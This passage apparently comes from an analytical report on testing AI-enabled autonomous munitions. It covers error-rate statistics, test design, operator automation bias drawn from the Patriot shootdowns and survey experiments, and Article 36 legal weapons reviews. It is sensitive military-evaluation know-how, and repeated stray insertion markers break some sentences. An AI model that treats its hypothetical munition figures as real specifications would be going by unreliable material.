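The third assumption fails when engineers retrain the recognizer. The new version may make mistakes that the old one didn't, so strictly speaking the count of clean encounters returns to zero. The Department of Defense warns in its AI guidebook that rapid changes to a system's configuration make it harder for testers to generalize from particular tests. Yet its directive requires evidence that engineers can reprogram a weapon's algorithms quickly. Both positions are reasonable, but an army that retrains its munition every month to keep up with enemy camouflage would need new test evidence each time.

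Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a system passes by luck. If engineers submit ten versions in turn, each right at the limit and each with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 40 percent. A reviewer who sees only the successful test would not know about the earlier attempts, so the test report should include the failed versions.

The Department of Defense suggests plotting failures over time to predict when a system will be good enough. If successive versions made wrongful attacks in 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 percent of encounters, extending the curve would give a forecast of 0.1 percent for the next one. That forecast can help a manager plan the schedule, but it can't replace a test of the next version. In its autonomy guidebook, the department also cautions that most such models do not account for changes in the environment.

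### What testers do when live trials are few

No program can run thousands of live encounters in every condition. The Department of Defense estimates that the possible combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, enemy action and friendly forces could easily number in the billions or trillions. Testers therefore have to get more information from each trial or use other evidence, and each method adds an assumption.

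In a designed experiment, testers choose the conditions of each trial instead of relying on the weather. Suppose they can run 400 live encounters, and the system makes a mistake in 2 percent of encounters in smoke. If only 1 percent of the encounters, or 4, are in smoke, the chance of seeing even one smoke-related mistake is about 8 percent. If half are in smoke, the chance rises to about 98 percent. Testers can then estimate the error rates with and without smoke separately and weight them by how often they expect smoke on the battlefield.

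The same approach can handle many conditions together. Eight conditions with two settings each, such as day or night and smoke or clear air, make 256 combinations. A well-chosen set of 16 is enough to estimate how each condition affects the recognizer's scores, provided that effects involving three or more conditions at once are small. Testers would use the scores rather than count wrongful attacks, because 16 encounters would probably produce none. They also have to identify conditions such as smoke beforehand, because the experiment can only estimate the effects of conditions they chose to vary.

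Department of Defense regulations require scientific test design of this kind. The autonomy guidebook also recommends sequential testing, in which testers use each round's results to choose the next round. They need to set the stopping rules in advance, or they will repeat the mistake of extending a test after a failure.

**Combinatorial coverage.** The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, defines combinatorial testing as a technique that aims to test all possible interactions of a system's inputs. Since the full set is usually too large, testers often settle for every pair of settings. Three conditions with two settings each have eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

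| Test | Air | Light | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Noon | Field |
| 2 | Clear | Dusk | Village |
| 3 | Smoke | Noon | Village |
| 4 | Smoke | Dusk | Field |

The saving grows quickly. With ten such conditions there are 1,024 combinations, and as few as six tests can cover every pair.

This method works if one or two conditions are enough to trigger a fault. The four tests above would miss a fault that appears only in a smoky village at dusk. The method also works best on faults that appear every time their conditions are met. If the munition errs in 2 percent of encounters in smoke, one test in smoke will almost certainly miss the problem. Testers can use coverage to find conditions they have not tested, but they can't use it to estimate an error rate for R2.

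**Earlier evidence.** Testers using Bayesian statistics start with a probability for each possible error rate and revise those probabilities as results come in. If they first treat every rate as equally likely, they need 2,994 clean encounters to be 95 percent sure that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, almost the same number as before. If they judge earlier trials to be equivalent to 2,000 clean encounters, they need only 994 more.

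The Bayesian result is also easier to interpret because it is the probability that this particular munition meets the limit. In the zero-failure rule, 95 percent is the minimum chance that a munition that doesn't meet the limit would fail the test.

That probability depends on how much weight testers give the earlier trials. If they give 10,000 failure-free simulated encounters a weight of one-tenth, those count as 1,000 live ones. If they give them full weight, they need no live encounters, which should raise suspicion. And if all the earlier trials took place in clear air, they provide no evidence about smoke, whatever their weight.

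**Simulation.** Simulating 30,000 encounters costs far less than flying them, but testers have to assume that the simulated munition makes mistakes about as often as the real one. A modest number of live trials can expose a large discrepancy. Suppose the simulation predicts a 0.2 percent error rate in smoke, but the true rate is 2 percent. In 200 live encounters in smoke, testers would see about 4 wrongful attacks on average, while the simulation predicts 0.4. If they reject the simulation whenever they see three or more, they will catch this tenfold underestimate about three times in four and reject an accurate simulation less than 1 percent of the time. They would usually miss a twofold underestimate, which could still decide whether the munition meets R2.

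**Assurance cases.** The program can combine the results of all these methods in an assurance case. For the claim that the munition will meet R2 in use, the narrower claims might be:

- The measured error rates are accurate for each condition.
- The assumed mix of conditions matches the planned operations.
- The simulation is accurate enough where live data are missing.
- The munition the army fields runs the software that testers examined.

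The smoke problem would appear as a challenge to the second claim. The Department of Defense points programs to Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a framework for building such arguments around learned components.

An assurance case makes it harder to hide a weak assumption behind a large number of trials. But reviewers still have to think of the important challenges, and the Department concedes that calculating overall confidence can be difficult. If a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each of the four claims, the chance that all four are true could be anywhere from 80 to 95 percent, depending on how the claims are related, and is about 81 percent if they are independent. The program might therefore report "95 percent confidence" in each claim when confidence in the whole argument should be much lower.

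In the autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense also says that a system can be certified on weaker evidence if it has a validated runtime monitor on board. That makes sense for R1 but not for R2, because the monitor can't tell a bus from a tank.

### Who decides what confidence is sufficient

Paul Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, called the directive's change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" "a softer requirement". The Arms Control Association counted six uses of the new phrase in the 2023 text and none in the original. It read the new version partly as a guide to getting weapons through review.

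The directive doesn't set a confidence level, which matters more than its softer wording, because no test could have proved what the old wording promised. R2 would require 1,609 encounters without a failure at 80 percent confidence and 4,603 at 99 percent, and a program office could describe either number as sufficient.

The Department of Defense ties the amount of testing to the harm a mistake could cause. Before development begins, senior officials must verify that the test plans will establish a weapon's reliability to a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement" or of interference by an unauthorized party. A munition that searches for targets near a town should therefore need stronger evidence than a jammer that can only disable equipment.

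For major programs and others under its oversight, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plans and judges whether the results provide sufficient confidence. The services' operational test agencies run the tests. The Department of Defense tells these agencies to define their own criteria for an adequate test, such as how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely the test data match the operational environment. The amount of testing depends partly on the assessed risk to users and missions.

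Under these rules, each program gets its own numbers. Neither the directive nor the two 2024 manuals set a maximum rate of wrongful attacks or a minimum level of confidence. The manual on AI-enabled systems also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. It covers the example munition's recognizer, which learned from labeled images, but would not cover the munition's search behavior if engineers trained that behavior by reinforcement learning.

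### Whether to publish a threshold

Human Rights Watch (2023) argues that transparency about weapons reviews builds trust, makes monitoring easier and promotes accountability. Its argument is about the reviews, but it also applies to numerical thresholds. If officials set a threshold before the test, they can't wait for the results and then decide that whatever confidence they have is enough. If they also publish it, outsiders can check their reasoning. Suppose the Pentagon announced that the example munition had met a limit of 1 in 1,000 after 300 clean live encounters. Anyone could calculate that those encounters supported only 1 in 100, and ask what other evidence made up the difference.

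Secrecy does have a military purpose. The Department of Defense requires officials to protect simulation reports that reveal a shortfall an adversary could exploit. An enemy who learned that the munition makes 40 times as many mistakes in smoke might light fires near a busy road. That is a reason to protect the results for each condition, but a much weaker reason to hide the standard the munition has to meet. An enemy could not tell from a public limit of 1 in 1,000 where the munition fails.

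A single public number would also fit some weapons badly, which is why the Pentagon left "appropriate" open. The Pentagon could instead publish different thresholds for different levels of potential harm, which would follow the directive's principle.

The more difficult objection is that, as with R4, programs would design their tests to meet the number. In the smoke example, the munition passes a test with 1 percent smoke but fails badly with 30 percent. A threshold would therefore need rules about test conditions. Publishing the expected mix of conditions might reveal how the military plans to fight, but the Pentagon could instead require each weapon to meet the limit separately in every major condition. The example munition would then fail in smoke, however rarely smoke appeared in the rest of the test. Each condition would require 2,995 clean encounters, or a written argument for accepting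 fewer.

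## Testing whether operators can exercise judgment

Engineers can press the example munition's abort button and time the signal to show that the button works. R4 is harder to meet because it requires trained operators to stop at least 90 percent of the wrongful attacks that testers stage. Testers need experiments to find out whether people will press the button when the munition dives at a bus and leave it alone when it dives at a tank.

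The Department of Defense's methods for such experiments are less developed than its methods for testing hardware. In its autonomy guidebook, the department concedes that its measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are "not yet comprehensive or mature". Patriot, an Army air defense system in service since the 1980s, shows the possible consequences of inadequately testing the operators' role.

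### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is also how the example munition works. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. The aircraft were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three aircrew died.

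The Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew checked for the coded reply that friendly aircraft send, got none and fired in self-defense. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several contributing causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators couldn't see the wider air picture.

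The Army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training hadn't focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, puts the time at less than 10 seconds. If Hawley is right, earlier warning might have saved the Tornado, but if the crew had a minute, they mainly lacked information and a reason to doubt the software.

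After this shootdown, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so that a person could take a second look before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how that safeguard failed. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen, and an officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, its missile homed in on the F/A-18. The standby setting had worked as designed, but the officer either didn't know or didn't remember what would happen when the launchers came off it.

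The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, Patriot faced nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board called for more operator oversight and control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

Because so many friendly aircraft were flying, Patriot's two shootdowns of them amounted to only about 1 in 20,000 sorties, but they made up 18 percent of the system's engagements.

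Earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but Hawley found that testers had never verified this. When the Army later tested revised software, similar mistakes were still frequent. Some crews in that test were poorly trained, and planners rewrote events to work around their weaknesses, which made the results a weaker guide to how the system would perform in war. The Army's evaluators could make the program office plan fixes for faulty hardware, but had no authority to make the training commands fix the training.

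### What testers measure

Testers can look for problems like these before a weapon is fielded by measuring five things.

| Measure | How testers collect it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Time from the target's appearance on the screen to the abort order | Many orders come after the cutoff |
| Detection of errors | Share of wrongful attacks that operators stop, and share of correct ones | The shares are similar |
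| Workload | Operators' ratings, and their performance on a second task such as answering the radio | They miss calls or stop watching the video |
| Awareness of the situation | Questions during a pause in the simulation, with the screen blank | They don't know what the munition is tracking or which mode it is in |
| Match between trust and reliability | How carefully operators check the munition where it errs often and where it rarely errs | They check equally in both |

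The definition of situational awareness that Hawley uses has three parts: perceiving one's surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. For the example munition, testers could ask the operator which vehicle it is following, whether other vehicles are nearby, and where they will be at impact. They should also ask what the munition will do if the operator does nothing. A similar question might have exposed the misunderstanding that led to the loss of the F/A-18.

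Operators may tend to rely on a system more than its accuracy justifies (automation bias) or to reject its advice even when it is better than their own judgment (algorithm aversion). *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion. In 1988 the cruiser's crew shot down an Iranian airliner although, according to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. A test that rewards operators only for overruling the system could therefore train them to reject good advice.

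Questionnaires alone can't supply these measures. Hawley saw Patriot testers rely on questionnaires for most of what they learned about operators. He objected that people new to a system "don't know what they don't know". An operator may sincerely report feeling in control of a munition while misreading its mode.

### A trial with wrongful attacks

A trial for R4 resembles the fake scam emails that companies send to find out whether employees will click on them. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a general version, in which an organization secretly puts mistakes into an AI system's advice and records whether users notice. They offer a procedure and no results, but it adapts well to the example munition:

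1. Testers choose the mistakes. They include some that are easy to see, such as a red bus on an empty road, and some that are hard, such as a truck under a tarpaulin.
2. They decide where the trial can safely take place. Nobody should plant a false target in a live combat mission, so they use a simulator or a range with inert warheads.
3. Typical operators, with the training the army plans to give them, supervise full 20-minute searches. They know that the munition can err, but not when it will.
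4. Testers record every abort order, its timing and the type of scene, including the correct attacks that operators stop.
5. Afterward they ask the operators what they saw and why they acted. An operator who aborted because the video froze did not recognize the bus.

Hunter and colleagues count people as over-reliant only if they follow bad advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. To apply that definition, testers have a second group of operators watch the same videos without the munition's labels and say whether each vehicle is armored. Suppose this group identifies 95 percent of the buses and trucks as unarmored, while the operators supervising the munition stop only 75 percent of the attacks on them. Then the labels or the time pressure are probably causing the extra mistakes, and better training or a better screen could help. If both groups manage only 60 percent, the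 video is probably too poor for anyone to judge.

Wrongful attacks also have to be rare in the trial. If half the attacks are wrong, operators will examine each one more closely than they would after weeks of correct attacks. Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people who monitor automated systems to stay vigilant, and quotes an Army general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

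Under the zero-failure rule, operators must catch 29 staged errors without a miss to show 90 percent success with 95 percent confidence, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Testers could recruit 29 operators and give each one 20 missions, with a single wrongful attack hidden at a random point. This would take 580 missions and up to 193 hours of supervision. Giving one operator all 29 errors would take far fewer resources, but it would test only that operator, who would come to expect errors after the first few.

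Operators who stop 95 percent of wrongful attacks have only a 23 percent chance of stopping all 29 staged in a test that allows no misses. A test that allows one miss needs 46 staged attacks to give the same statistical confidence.

### The time budget for R4

Operators can fail R4 even if they recognize every mistake, because recognition takes time. Under R3, an operator who first sees the target when the 10-second dive begins has 6 seconds to decide, after subtracting the 3-second cutoff and the 1-second link delay. If the designers have the munition display its target 2 seconds before the dive, the operator has 8 seconds.

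Decision times usually have a long tail. Most people answer quickly, and a few take much longer. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, describes this pattern well. Let the median be 5 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithms 0.5. About two-thirds of decisions then take between 3 and 8.2 seconds. The share that takes longer than 8 seconds is

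1 − Φ(ln(8/5) / 0.5) = 1 − Φ(0.94) ≈ 0.17

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. About 17 percent of aborts come too late, so the best possible score on R4 is 83 percent. The chance of passing the 29-error test is about 1 in 250.

The average decision in this example takes 5.7 seconds, well under the 8 available, so a test report that gave only the average would not show the problem.

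To get 90 percent of the orders in on time, the designers must allow enough time for 90 percent of people to decide. That is 5 × *e*^(1.28 × 0.5), or about 9.5 seconds. Adding 4 seconds for the cutoff and the link gives 13.5 seconds of notice.

| Notice before impact | Time to decide | Aborts that come too late |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 6 s | 36% |
| 12 s | 8 s | 17% |
| 13.5 s | 9.5 s | 10% |
| 16 s | 12 s | 4% |
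| 20 s | 16 s | 1% |

These figures assume that operators eventually recognize every error. If they recognize 95 percent, about 95 percent of the resulting orders must also arrive in time, which requires 15.2 seconds of notice. If they recognize only 90 percent, every resulting order must arrive in time, and no practical amount of notice can ensure that.

With more notice, the munition is farther away when it alerts the operator to the target, so the vehicle looks smaller on the screen and may be harder to recognize. Median decision time could rise as well, so the program office can't calculate the right notice from one set of decision times and has to repeat the trial with the new timing. It could also shorten the 3-second cutoff or slow the dive, although a slower munition is easier to shoot down.

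### Experiments on automation bias

Even with enough time, an operator may accept the machine's answer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to a machine's advice in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They practiced on five images with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more images in which part of the aircraft was hidden.

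After giving an answer, participants in most rounds received advice from what the survey described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of switching on an algorithm's advice. The chance rose to 25 percent among people with somewhat more and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make operators more trusting without making them better at noticing mistakes.

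The experiment is limited as evidence about trained crews because participants got an average of only 2.65 of the 5 practice images right, barely better than guessing between two answers. Following advice is not obviously a mistake for someone who can't do the task. Switching answers isn't an error in itself either, since much of the advice was correct.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice images right, against 52 percent for the public group. On the easier images, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the researchers estimated how often people changed their answers to follow an algorithm's wrong advice. After adjusting for age, sex, practice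 scores and attitudes to AI, they put the rate at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public group.

The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't prove it, because the cadets were also volunteers, had chosen a military career, and took the survey three years after the public did. Still, the result is direct evidence that future officers don't simply defer to a machine.

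Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that training had not reduced algorithm aversion. These figures are probably too high. Each cadet saw five easier images, with advice from an algorithm on about 44 percent of them, or about 519 trials in total. The analysis covers 516 trials, so it seems to include those in which the correct advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, it counts cadets who kept that answer as rejecting advice they agreed with.

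How the adviser was described affected the cadets more than whether it was human. They switched nearly twice as often when the survey said the adviser had been extensively tested. The advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the result shows only that cadets respond to claims about testing, although Kahn and colleagues see it as well-calibrated trust. If an army tells its operators that the munition has passed R2, they may check it less, whether or not the test included smoke.

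The cadets' 8.3 percent can't be treated as a 92 percent success rate that passes R4, because the tasks differ too much. Cadets answered before they saw any advice, while the operator sees the munition's choice from the start. Cadets also had to act to follow bad advice, since their own answer stood unless they changed it. The operator can let a wrongful attack happen by doing nothing, and Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. The cadets also didn't have to sit through 19 minutes of empty fields before deciding, as the operator does.

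The design of the display can also matter as much as the operator. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a set of case studies from a Georgetown University research center, finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. A contractor who redesigns the munition's display should therefore expect to repeat the R4 trial, even if the recognizer hasn't changed.

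### Why R2 and R4 cannot simply be multiplied

R4 allows operators to miss 10 percent of wrongful attacks. Multiplying that by R2's limit gives 1 wrongful strike in 10,000 encounters, but this figure holds only if operators catch the munition's own mistakes as often as they catch staged ones.

The chance of a wrongful strike equals the chance that the munition attacks wrongly times the chance that the operator fails to stop it *given that the munition has made that mistake*. The condition matters because software and people can struggle with the same scenes, such as a truck seen through smoke, at a distance, in low light or under camouflage.

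Suppose operators stop 98 percent of wrongful attacks in clear scenes and 50 percent in confusing ones. If five-sixths of the staged errors occur in clear scenes, operators stop 90 percent overall and meet R4. But the munition rarely errs in clear scenes. If three-quarters of its real errors occur in confusing ones, operators stop only 62 percent (0.25 × 98 + 0.75 × 50). The rate of wrongful strikes is then 3.8 in 10,000, nearly four times what the multiplication gives.

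The aircraft experiments share this problem. Their designers assigned wrong advice at random, so it was as likely to accompany a clear image as a confusing one. A real recognizer would make mistakes more often on confusing images, where people have the least basis for overruling it.

Testers can get a better estimate by saving the video from every wrongful attack the munition makes in simulation and on the range, then showing those scenes to operators who have not seen them. This works only if testers have recorded enough mistakes, and a munition that meets R2 makes few. Lowering the recognizer's attack threshold would produce more, but people may spot the extra mistakes more easily than those the munition makes at its normal setting.

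Improving the munition can also make its operators worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If engineers halve the munition's errors but operators then miss twice the share of those that remain, the number of wrongful strikes stays the same. The program office should therefore repeat the R4 trial after a major improvement in R2, with operators who have had time to get used to the better munition.

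### Targeting speed in the Iran campaign

The 2026 war with Iran raised the same questions about people who approve targets at headquarters. US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System extensively. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg, write that the system gave senior commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days and helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short period.

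That shows that AI contributed to the campaign's speed, but not that it caused any particular mistake. The argument centered on the strike on a girls' school in Minab. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The outdated data reportedly behind the strike could mislead someone using paper maps as easily as someone using Maven, though a fast process could have made the error harder to catch.

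*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, want lawmakers to ask defense officials how they use AI for targeting and what protects civilians. An experiment could partly test whether human approval is enough. An officer who approves 30 targets an hour has two minutes for each, including any time spent checking how old the data are. Testers could plant outdated records among the proposed targets, raise the number of targets per hour in steps and find the rate at which officers stop catching them.

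Such a trial should use the headquarters' real procedures, because the procedures themselves can cause errors. The Patriot crews, for example, had followed their training. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a military instructs its people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organization and not from individual bias.

### Judgment before launch or at each attack

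R4 measures what an operator does in the last few seconds, but people disagree about whether judgment belongs there. Some hold that the commander exercises judgment before launch by choosing the place, time and weapon, which the directive allows. A commander has hours to consult maps, intelligence and lawyers, while the operator has 8 seconds and a small picture. Defense against a large missile attack may leave no alternative to relying on the commander's earlier judgment. Even Hawley, who has studied Patriot's failures for decades, accepts that such an attack could overwhelm operators who tried to control each shot.

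On the other view, a person has to decide on each target at the time of the attack. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for this in close ground combat. Ramos writes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but that on a city street a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Someone has to infer intent from context, and no commander can do that before launch for people who have not yet arrived.

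Ramos's own experience complicates the argument, because a live human decision did not prevent a mistake. As a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorized fire on the wrong location after snipers, machine gunners and radio intercepts all seemed to agree, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concedes that AI might have helped by flagging contradictions, but still wants a person to make the decision and take responsibility for it.

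Each view implies different tests. If judgment belongs before launch, testers should examine commanders:

- They could give a commander the same mission with 20 civilian vehicles in the box and then with 200, and see whether the plan changes.
- They could put an error into the planning data, such as a school that an old map shows as a depot, and record whether anyone finds it.
- They could compare the commander's forecast of civilian traffic with what enters the box during the 20 minutes.

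The last one tests the main assumption behind judgment before launch, which is that the commander can foresee the conditions of the attack. If commanders expect 20 vehicles and the munition regularly encounters 200, they are creating a different risk from the one they accepted. A shorter search or a smaller search area would make their forecasts more accurate, and testers could measure by how much.

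If operators are expected to exercise judgment at each attack, they need to be tested on harder scenes than R4 requires, including some with real tanks that would be wrong to attack, such as the one beside a farmhouse. Eight seconds may be too short for such decisions.

The design might have to change as well. The example munition attacks unless someone objects, so a slow operator allows a wrongful strike. If it attacked only after someone approved, the same 17 percent of slow decisions would let some tanks escape but would not lead to strikes on buses. Testers would then measure how many wrongful attacks operators approve. An enemy could also stop every attack by jamming the link, a risk that may be worth accepting near a town but not against an armored column in open country.

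For the example munition, the case for judgment before launch is strong in the quiet box, where traffic is light and a forecast will usually hold for 20 minutes. The case is weak in the busy box because the commander can't know who will drive past. There, the program office should count the operator as a safeguard in its risk estimate only if trials show that people stop the mistakes this munition makes. Otherwise, the munition alone would have to keep wrongful strikes to 1 in 10,000 encounters, and showing that would take about 30,000 encounters without a wrongful strike instead of 3,000.

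## The legal review of a new weapon

The example munition could meet R1 to R4 and still be unlawful to use in some places. Lawyers identify those places during a legal weapons review, in which a state checks whether it can lawfully use a new weapon. They need much of the evidence that testers collect, but the law sets no figure to compare it with, and the limit in R2 is the program office's own choice.

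### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law "in some or all circumstances". This review covers every rule that binds the state, which can include human rights and environmental law as well as the law of war.

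The duty to review begins when a state starts to study a weapon and continues while the state develops, buys or adopts it. Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the first check can be light and later ones more thorough. A state that buys a weapon can't rely on the seller's assurances or on another state's review.

Article 36 does not specify who should conduct the review. Buchan thinks a standing committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser could do it, but doubts that a commander in the field would have enough technical help to review AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a stricter view, holding that each party needs at least a formal standing procedure and that other parties may ask about it.

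More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but fewer than 20 are known to review new weapons, according to a 2019 figure that Buchan cites. Others may do so secretly. Even so, Jevglevskaja describes the article as "marked by poor implementation" in *International Law and Weapons Review*.

The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Under the January 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon that needs senior review also needs a preliminary legal review before formal development and another before fielding. Israel, also not a party, reviews its weapons too and calls this the best way to ensure they are lawful.

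A state that hasn't joined Additional Protocol I still has good reason to review new weapons, because other rules forbid it to use certain weapons and it is cheaper to find a legal problem in a design than in a finished arsenal. Buchan argues that such a state also has a legal duty to review them. The 1949 Geneva Conventions, which the United States has joined, require states to ensure respect for the law of war, and in Buchan's view a state can't do so if it fields weapons without checking them. This duty would be narrower than the one in Article 36 of the Protocol, since it would apply only before fielding and cover only the law of war. If the American reviews rest on policy alone, the Pentagon could narrow them by rewriting its own rules, while a party to the Protocol would still have to meet the requirements of Article 36.

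### Describing the weapon and checking for specific bans

Most states that publish a method follow roughly the same steps. Colonel Damian Copeland of the Australian Defence Force lists them in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). Reviewers decide whether the item needs a review, check whether a treaty specifically bans it, apply the general bans on certain effects, and then add any limits from national policy.

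Reviewers start with a description of the weapon and its normal or expected use. They don't have to consider every possible misuse, because soldiers can misuse any weapon. For the example munition, they need the technical specifications, the concept of operations and the test reports. They also need the expected mix of conditions, including smoke, where the recognizer makes far more mistakes.

A program office could make the review easier by describing only quiet, clear, rural searches, but the approval would then cover only those searches. A commander who sent the munition into the busy search area would be using it in a way no lawyer had reviewed.

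The lawyer next checks whether any treaty specifically bans or restricts the weapon. Such treaties cover chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, among others. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, so for the example munition this step mostly concerns the warhead. The lawyer needs only a parts list and warhead test results, which engineers can supply.

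The answer can differ between countries. Britain and Australia have joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions, and the United States has not. If the designers replaced the munition's single warhead with dozens of small unguided bomblets, British and Australian reviewers would have to reject it, but American reviewers would not have to on that ground.

### Unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate effects

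The ban on unnecessary suffering protects combatants from injuries that serve no military purpose. Reviewers need evidence from ballistics tests and medical experts about what the warhead does to the human body. The learned component is almost irrelevant to this question. If the example munition carries an ordinary anti-armor warhead, it should pass.

A condition that reviewers attach can still create work for software engineers. Buchan discusses autonomous incendiary weapons, which reviewers could allow against structures and empty vehicles but not against people. To comply, the weapon or its operator would have to tell whether a vehicle is empty. Testers would then need a requirement for that ability, with a threshold and trials, as they needed R2.

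A weapon is indiscriminate if its users can't direct it at a specific military target or can't limit its effects as the law requires. Engineers can measure how far a conventional missile lands from its aim point. The example munition could select a school bus and hit its exact center, so the lawyer also needs to know how often it selects the wrong vehicle, and in what surroundings.

Suppose each search box contains two armored vehicles, and the recognizer finds 95 percent of them but mistakes 1 non-target in 1,000 for an armored vehicle. Over many searches of the quiet box, with 20 non-targets, about 1 percent of the vehicles it marks for attack would be non-targets. In the busy box, with 200, the share would be about 10 percent. If smoke covered the busy box and raised the rate of mistaken non-targets to 2 percent, about two-thirds of the marked vehicles would be non-targets, even if the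 recognizer still found 95 percent of the armored vehicles.

The munition is therefore not indiscriminate in every use, because it nearly always marks military targets in the quiet box. But a lawyer could hardly defend sending it into a busy, smoky box, and a single finding of "lawful" would hide the difference between the two uses.

Some lawyers would also test a new weapon against the Martens Clause, an old provision repeated in the Protocol. The clause protects people in cases that no treaty covers through "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". On one reading, a weapon that violates those principles is unlawful even if it breaks no other rule, which could prohibit any weapon that chooses human targets by itself. Buchan rejects this reading because states have not followed it in practice, and treats the clause as a guide to interpreting other rules.

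### Turning the targeting rules into test evidence

A traditional review does not cover the rules on targeting, because a commander normally applies them to each attack. Copeland argues in the Lieber Institute article that this leaves a gap when the weapon carries out part of the targeting. Copeland proposes a "functional review" of the software. Reviewers identify each function that the law regulates, decide what standard it must meet, and obtain test data on how it performs in different settings. They also determine how much human control the function needs and who is responsible for it.

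Three rules matter most:

| Rule | What the lawyer needs to know | What engineers can supply | What they can't supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction: attack only military targets | Which protected vehicles the munition attacks, and when | Error rates by vehicle type and condition | A reliable rate for rare cases, such as a surrendering crew |
| Proportionality: no attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage | Who might be near the target, and what the target is worth | The warhead's danger distance and the accuracy of its impacts | A measure of "excessive" |
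| Precautions: do everything feasible to reduce civilian harm | Whether people can spot a mistake and stop the attack | Abort times and operator trials | A decision about what is feasible in a particular battle |

To assess distinction, the lawyer has to ask about particular kinds of non-target, but R2 gives only one average error rate for all of them. An armored ambulance, for example, is a protected vehicle that looks much like a legitimate target. If only 10 of 3,000 error-free test encounters involved armored ambulances, testers could rule out only error rates above 26 percent for those vehicles, so the munition could pass R2 and still attack one in five of them.

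A surrendering tank crew is a harder problem because their vehicle is still a tank, so even a perfect recognizer would mark it. Unless engineers build and test a way to detect surrender, the lawyer has to assume the munition will attack, and ask whether the operator could notice the surrender and stop the munition within 8 seconds.

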